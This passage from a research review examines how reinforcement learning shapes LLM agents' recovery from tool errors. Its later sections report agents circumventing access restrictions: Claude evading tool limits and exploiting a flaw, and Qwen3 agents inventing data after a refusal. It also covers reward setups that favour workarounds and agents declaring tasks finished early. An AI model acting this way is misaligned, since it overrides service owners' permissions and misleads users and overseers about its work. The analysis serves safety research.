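Training reduced the share of tasks with a loop from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps per task from 15.0 to 4.7, but the success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose more in larger models. With 32 billion parameters, it rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of tasks with a loop fell from 38.5% to 12.9%.

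After training, the 8-billion-parameter model often avoided loops by declaring the task finished early. The researchers stopped rollouts at 250 points where the untrained model had begun to loop, then had the untrained and trained versions each choose the next action. The share of cases in which the model repeated the call fell from 15.6% before training to 6.0% after, while the share in which it declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The share in which it chose the action that had originally ended the loop stayed at about 20%.

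The DPO formula allows this outcome, because a model can reduce the loss by making the rejected action less likely without making the preferred one more likely. At a higher learning rate, the model looped in only 0.7% of tasks, but it took an average of 1.6 steps and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

Chen and colleagues at Google also tried using GRPO to teach the model to avoid loops. A penalty at each repeated call reduced loops to 15.0% of tasks, while a single reward at the end of each rollout reduced them only to 47.3%. This supports the idea that an end-of-rollout score is a weak way to correct a particular call, even when the score is based on that mistake.

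The definition of a loop can include sensible lookups of documentation. An agent may be right to reread a function's description if the harness has removed it from the history, but the second lookup counts as a loop because it returns the same text. A version of DeLoop with training pairs from several environments reduced the share of AppWorld tasks with loops from 73.7% to 40.9%, while the completion rate fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. The study did not report whether the agent read less documentation.

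### When to retry, switch or abstain

Repeating a call can also be the right way to recover. If a server is briefly overloaded, the same request may work a moment later. If the service is down throughout the task, the agent needs another way to complete it, and if none works, it should stop and say so.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, a study from Amazon, built these three cases into existing benchmarks:

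- **Retry.** The original tool still works, apart from temporary failures.
- **Switch.** One tool stays blocked throughout the task, but another can provide the same information.
- **Abstain.** Every route to a solution stays blocked.

Without this distinction, an agent that always retries can look good just because the failures happen to go away. Each call to a tool that is not blocked has a 40% chance of a simulated failure, up to five failures per task. Six kinds of failure produce an error message, such as a timeout or an unknown field. The other three produce no error message and instead return missing, outdated or slightly wrong data.

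The researchers compared two ways to help a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recover from errors. The first was to add recovery information to its prompt while it worked, including alternative tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often tasks had succeeded after each kind of error. The second was to train it by reinforcement learning on tasks with simulated failures. They kept the recovery information in the prompt during this training because the untrained model rarely recovered without it.

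The table gives completion rates on 402 retail tasks held out from training.

| Model | No failures | Failures, original tools | Failures, extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with recovery information | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, information removed | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with recovery information | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

With the original tools, recovery information raised the untrained model's completion rate by 16.8 points. Reinforcement learning produced a gain of 6.3 points that remained after the researchers removed the information. Much of what an agent needs to know after a failure is specific to the service, such as which other tool returns the same data, and is easier to supply than to teach through rewards.

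Most of the information's benefit came from the list of alternatives and the rules. In a test on all 1,339 retail tasks, they raised completion by 10.5 points on their own, while the estimates alone raised it by 1.7 points. However, the 16.8-point gain also relied on updating the estimates during the test with the benchmark's results showing whether the agent had succeeded at each task, which a deployed agent may never learn.

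Information helped most with timeouts and server errors, where the rule to retry applies directly. When a tool returned slightly wrong values, information lowered completion by 4.6 points, while adding training raised completion by 10.5. Training also added 12.5 points when the tool rejected a field name or reported a missing field, errors an agent might otherwise resolve by reading documentation.

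Ordinary GRPO left completion under simulated failures at 23.0%, compared with 23.2% for the untrained model on the same tasks. It did not improve performance without failures either, so this run provides little evidence on whether outcome-based training also improves recovery when it succeeds.

The evidence on retrying and switching is better than the evidence on abstaining. Chen and colleagues at Amazon included impossible tasks in training, but they didn't reward agents for stopping correctly and tested them only on solvable tasks. The simulation also makes retrying safer than it sometimes is. Simulated calls that time out never take effect, but a real payment might go through before the connection fails, and retrying would then pay twice.

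### What the methods need, and how far their gains carry over

| Method | Needed for training | Errors in the main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission-GRPO | Correct next calls; an error simulator built with a stronger model's help | The agent's own | Recovery rate 5.7 points above GRPO |
| ReflectPO | A stronger model; states that can be saved and restored | The agent's own | Share of errors repaired 2.5 points above Reinforce++ |
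| SENTINEL | A model to diagnose failures and write tasks; an environment to check them | The agent's own | Completion 5.9 points above general training; recovery not measured |
| DeLoop | A record of calls and results | The agent's own repeated calls | Tasks with loops down from 57.3% to 6.1% |
| Bench2Robust's training | Simulated failures; a list of equivalent tools | Simulated | Completion up 6.3 points without recovery information |

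Restoring an earlier state is practical in a simulated world like AppWorld, but not in a live service, where an email the agent has sent can't be recalled. Fission-GRPO avoids this problem because it never executes the calls in training, but it needs a correct next call for every decision. If a task can be solved in many ways, a sensible lookup could be counted as a mistake.

Methods that use a stronger model may also pass on some of its knowledge to the agent. Fission-GRPO loses most of its gain when generic messages replace the simulator's help. Li and Cai did not test hints written by the agent itself, so it is unclear how much ReflectPO depends on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

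Fission-GRPO and ReflectPO only modestly improved recovery from natural errors with tools the agents had not trained on. Fission-GRPO's effect on overall performance varied. On the retail tasks of τ-Bench, an earlier version of τ²-Bench, it scored 51.3%, compared with 39.1% for GRPO. On the τ²-Bench retail tasks, it beat GRPO by 8.7 points but scored 2.7 points lower than Dr. GRPO. SENTINEL's test used new customers and orders, but the same tools and shop policies as its training.

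DeLoop's reduction in repeated calls carried over well to BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, where a model trained only on CodeGym pairs looped in 6.4% of tasks, down from 22.4%. Bench2Robust's training carried over less. Without recovery information, the retail-trained model gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points (three of 200 tasks) on BFCL.

Only the DeLoop study tested its trained and untrained models on the same natural mistakes. That test revealed the tendency to finish early, which the drop in loops had hidden. Fission-GRPO and ReflectPO need the same kind of test, with every rollout run to the end so that researchers can also count documentation lookups and completed tasks.

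## Learned habits when documentation is wrong or an error means stop

AppWorld is more predictable than most software. By design, its functions never fail temporarily, every task has a solution, and the instructions are clear enough for a program to check the result. Nobody in the simulated world tries to deceive the agent, and the agent has no user to ask for confirmation before it makes a payment. The mathematics of the Apple study depends on this predictability. Chen and colleagues treat each turn as rerunning all the agent's code so far from the same starting database, which works only if the same call always returns the same result.

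An agent trained there could learn to trust every page of documentation and to treat every error as something to fix. Three studies from 2026 tested agents under less orderly conditions. They used existing models without further training, so they show the problems a trained agent would face, but not whether reinforcement learning would help or harm it.

### Documentation that leaves things out

Reading first helps less when the documentation is wrong. In the earlier example of five unfamiliar calls, where any wrong call is fatal, an agent that read everything succeeded 77% of the time and one that guessed succeeded 8% of the time. If the documentation were wrong for one function in five, and every call based on a wrong page failed, the reading agent's success rate would drop to 25%. If about 37% of the pages were wrong, reading would be no better than guessing.

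Missing information is a related problem. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) took BFCL tasks with two to four functions each, replaced the function names with meaningless ones and deleted the documentation. Easier versions restored either a description of each function or the names of its parameters.

When OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini had function descriptions but no information about parameters, they repeatedly called the functions without arguments and completed none of the tasks. A stronger habit of reading documentation could not have helped, because the models already had all the available text.

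In the researchers' method, ToolObserver, the agent attempts the task, then a second model reads the calls and responses, including any error messages, and rewrites the documentation. The agent tries again with the new version. This raised task completion from zero to 86% after fewer than three rounds on average, compared with 95% for agents with the full original documentation. The method had no access to the correct answers on these tasks.

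GPT-5 reached 80% when it started with only the meaningless names. Play2Prompt, a competing method that tries each function separately before the task begins, reached 44% and used about 7.5 times as many tokens.

For an undocumented function, then, guessing first can be sensible, since the error message may contain the fact the documentation lacks. Late in training, the Apple agent did something similar when it called `search_contacts` before reading about it. But trial and error is safe in these BFCL tasks because they involve things like fetching the weather or calculating the area of a polygon, whereas an agent that experiments with a payment function may send real money.

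Some tools are difficult to describe. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent plays chess by choosing one of several engines to pick each move. The engines specialise in different phases of the game, but the agent is not told which engine suits which phase. GPT-5 initially chose the best engine 23.5% of the time, about chance level for four engines. Descriptions learned from 200 training examples raised this to 40.1%, and accurate descriptions raised it to 64.4%.

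Uneven documentation can also mislead an agent. When the engines differed in strength, Play2Prompt described the second-strongest engine clearly and the strongest vaguely. GPT-5 then always picked the second-strongest.

ToolObserver writes what the agent learns into the documentation, whereas reinforcement learning would change the model. Reward can teach an agent to check a description against what the function does only if checking improves its score in some rollouts. That cannot happen if every description in training is correct. Developers would have to include functions with missing or false descriptions, along with enough accurately described ones that the agent does not stop reading descriptions.

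### One error message, several ways to deliver it

Even a clear error message can have different effects depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They first sorted errors by the right response to each.

| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
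| Temporary | The server is unavailable (error 503) | Repeat the call |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service refuses access because the agent has no token (error 403) | Stop and tell the user |

Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. The agent might need to try another path, use another command, or report the problem.

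An error normally reaches the model inside the tool's response. When it did, five of the six models in the first experiment each repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors, and one of the five never did. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call from the conversation and described the failure in a note attached to the user's request, the same five models responded correctly to temporary and fixable errors almost every time.

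The change also made Meta's Llama models much less likely to stop after an unrecoverable error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors in the normal form, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B stopped in none of 60 cases, even when the researchers added the sentence "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 when they put the note in a new user message after the failed call.

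Most of these notes also included advice on what to do next, so the experiments largely measure whether a model follows advice rather than whether it can diagnose an error. They still show that a model can respond well to an error in one form and badly to the same error in another.

An agent usually trains in one harness, which returns errors in one form, so its recovery habit could depend on that form, much as the small BFCL models lost the ability to write calls in their training format but kept it in another. Researchers could test this by giving a trained agent and its base model the same failed calls, with the error messages in several forms.

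Woo and colleagues also built software that detects errors and adds the notes automatically. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, some temporary and some permanent. When failures came with an error message, the software raised the pass rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for models with 32 to 70 billion. It added the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors, and no advice for most of the others. An alternative given the exact type of every failure scored another 17 to 19 points higher. Knowing whether an error is temporary or permanent may therefore matter at least as much as where the message appears.

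### Failures without an error message

Recovery habits depend on the agent noticing a failure. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies results that are wrong but arrive in the expected format, such as a negative price. It cites a case from a working system in which an agent mistook a stored error page for real content and wrote a confident analysis of it.

Their monitor checks each result against rules that a program derives from normal runs or from published descriptions of the data. For example, prices must be positive, and an order's status must be one of the known values. If a result breaks a rule, the monitor adds a notice that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent can ignore the notice.

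On 80 ToolMaze tasks with silent failures, four models completed 10.9% of attempts without the monitor and 28.1% with it. Their prompt already included an instruction to inspect unexpected results, and giving them more room to reason did not produce the same gain.

The notice helped because it listed other tools to try. In a separate test, a warning without the list left completion at its original level, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. After a notice with the list, agents switched to a suggested tool about half the time and repeated the same call only 14% of the time.

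The monitor made no overall difference on AppWorld. The researchers removed a field from a response or changed the field's data type in 32 tasks from Test-Normal. The monitor flagged a problem in every run, but DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 25 tasks with the notices and 25 without. The model could usually finish despite the fault, so the notices had little room to help.

However, a completed task can still contain a bad result. In a further experiment, the researchers based the faults on incidents from a working system. Among the runs they could trace, the agent carried a corrupted value into later steps about a fifth of the time, and roughly two-thirds of those runs still passed the benchmark's tests. An outcome reward would count those runs as successes and so make the agent more likely to use corrupted values without checking them.

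A silent failure can teach an agent to check its results only if using the bad result lowers the score. The early Apple agent's mistake about roommates met this condition because the tests could detect that the agent had liked the wrong payments. A wrong number in a draft doesn't lower the score if no test examines it.

### A malformed call and a refusal

A call can fail because the agent misspelled a parameter or because the service refused access. The agent should correct a misspelling, but a refusal may be what the service's owner intended, so the agent should then stop or ask someone with the authority to grant access.

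AppWorld makes it particularly easy to confuse errors an agent should fix with errors that mean stop. Late in training, the Apple agent was right to respond to error 401 by logging in with the user's credentials, because the user owned the account and had given it the task. But an agent rewarded many times for this might learn the broader rule of looking for credentials whenever a service denies access. The same steps would be a breach if the account belonged to someone else. Chen and colleagues' tests on AppWorld cannot show whether their agent learned this broader rule or a narrower one.

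The give-up rate, the usual measure of recovery, fell by two-thirds in the Apple study, but it would not distinguish an agent that respects a refusal from one that gives up.

Woo and colleagues ran a small test of what a coding agent does after a refusal, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model had six tasks that required data from a service that denied access. In the 12 runs with ordinary error messages, the agent reported the problem in seven and wrote a results file anyway in five, which it could only have done by inventing the data. It contacted the service an average of 7.7 times per run with Qwen3-8B and 3.8 times with Qwen3-32B. When the software added its notes, the agent made one request in each run, reported the refusal and wrote no file.

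An outcome reward does not automatically favour the honest report. In a hypothetical group of six attempts at a task whose only permitted route is closed, four stop and tell the user, and two get around the restriction and finish. The leave-one-out rule gives these advantages:

| What the tests accept | Stopping | Working around |
|---|---|---|
| Any completed task | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Only a task completed by permitted means | 0 | 0 |
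| An accurate report of the refusal, with no workaround | +0.4 | −0.8 |

If only completing the task earns reward, training discourages stopping and encourages the workaround. Penalising the workaround removes that incentive, but then all six attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For the agent to learn to stop, the tests must also count stopping as a success.

AppWorld's tests check for changes the user did not ask for, so they penalise some workarounds. With partial credit, though, the penalty may be too small. A workaround that fails one of six tests earns 0.83, while an agent that stops might pass only the two tests for unwanted changes and earn 0.33. The all-or-nothing reward avoids this problem by giving both attempts zero.

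Neither version can detect a workaround that only reads information, such as opening a file the agent has no permission to see, because the database stays the same. The tests would have to examine the agent's calls as well as the final state to penalise that.

### Workarounds by Claude

Agents have also worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude got around restrictions in two of them, by reaching data that required a token or a fee and by evading limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. The other two were exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

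Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than earlier incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic found that the models had never departed from the exercises it set, and that in some cases they had tried to stop. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos 5 a record of one incident, edited to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions.

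Individual cases cannot establish that reinforcement learning caused this behavior. A model might work around a restriction because of its earlier training, its task instructions, or a mistaken belief that it is in a test. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would have to compare how the model responds to the same refusal before and after reinforcement learning, as Kejian Zhu and colleagues did with failed BFCL calls.

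Developers can also enforce a stop from outside the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe aggressively or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it detects an attempt, it blocks the action before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects other systems even if the agent has learned to persist, but only against behaviour the classifier can recognise.

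### Tasks in which stopping or asking earns reward

Training an agent to respect refusals would require tasks that it cannot properly complete. The agent would pass if it left the data unchanged and gave the user the correct reason for stopping. ToolMaze already scores permanent failures similarly, since a model passes by stopping. Bench2Robust's training also included impossible tasks, but gave no reward for stopping correctly.

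Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen stopping if the base model never stops. The coding agent's seven honest reports in 12 runs suggest that this need not be a problem, at least for models like Qwen3. Groups of attempts would often include both honest reports and inventions, and the difference in their scores would reinforce honest reporting.

Training only on impossible tasks would teach the agent to stop too soon. In the DeLoop experiments, a model trained to avoid repeated calls learned to declare tasks finished early, and a reward for stopping could have the same effect. The training set should therefore include pairs of similar tasks, such as one where a 401 error means the agent still needs to log in to the user's own account and another where the account belongs to someone else and the agent should stop.

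The agent also needs enough information to tell genuine refusals from errors it is permitted to work around. Without any, it would do best to respond to every error in whichever way scores higher on average. Suppose it can log in and finish the task 90% of the time when access is permitted, and that it scores 1 for stopping at a genuine refusal and 0 for stopping unnecessarily. It would score higher by always persisting unless at least 47% of the errors were genuine refusals. If the prompt or the error message clearly stated whose permission the agent has, the reward could favour a different response in each case.

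Temporary failures would need similar variety. If every retry in training is harmless, the agent has no reason to check whether the first attempt succeeded. Some simulated payments should go through just before the connection fails. An agent that repeats the payment would pay twice and fail the test for unwanted changes, while one that checks the transaction history first would pass. Woo and colleagues recommend advising a retry only when repeating the call is known to be safe, but their experiments did not measure such side effects.

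An agent can learn to ask questions only if someone in training can answer them. If a user with two roommates tells the agent to pay "my roommate" back, an agent that guesses will be right about half the time. With a simulated user who replies to questions, an agent that asks would do much better, so the reward would favour asking even if no test checked whether the agent asked. When instructions are clear, a question should use up a turn or slightly lower the score. Otherwise the agent could ask before every action without penalty.

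Confirmation is harder to teach this way, because the user will usually say yes. An agent that pays without asking would then earn the same reward as one that asks, and would save a turn. Asking would earn more reward only if some simulated users refused or corrected the amount, or if the tests failed any large payment the user had not approved first.
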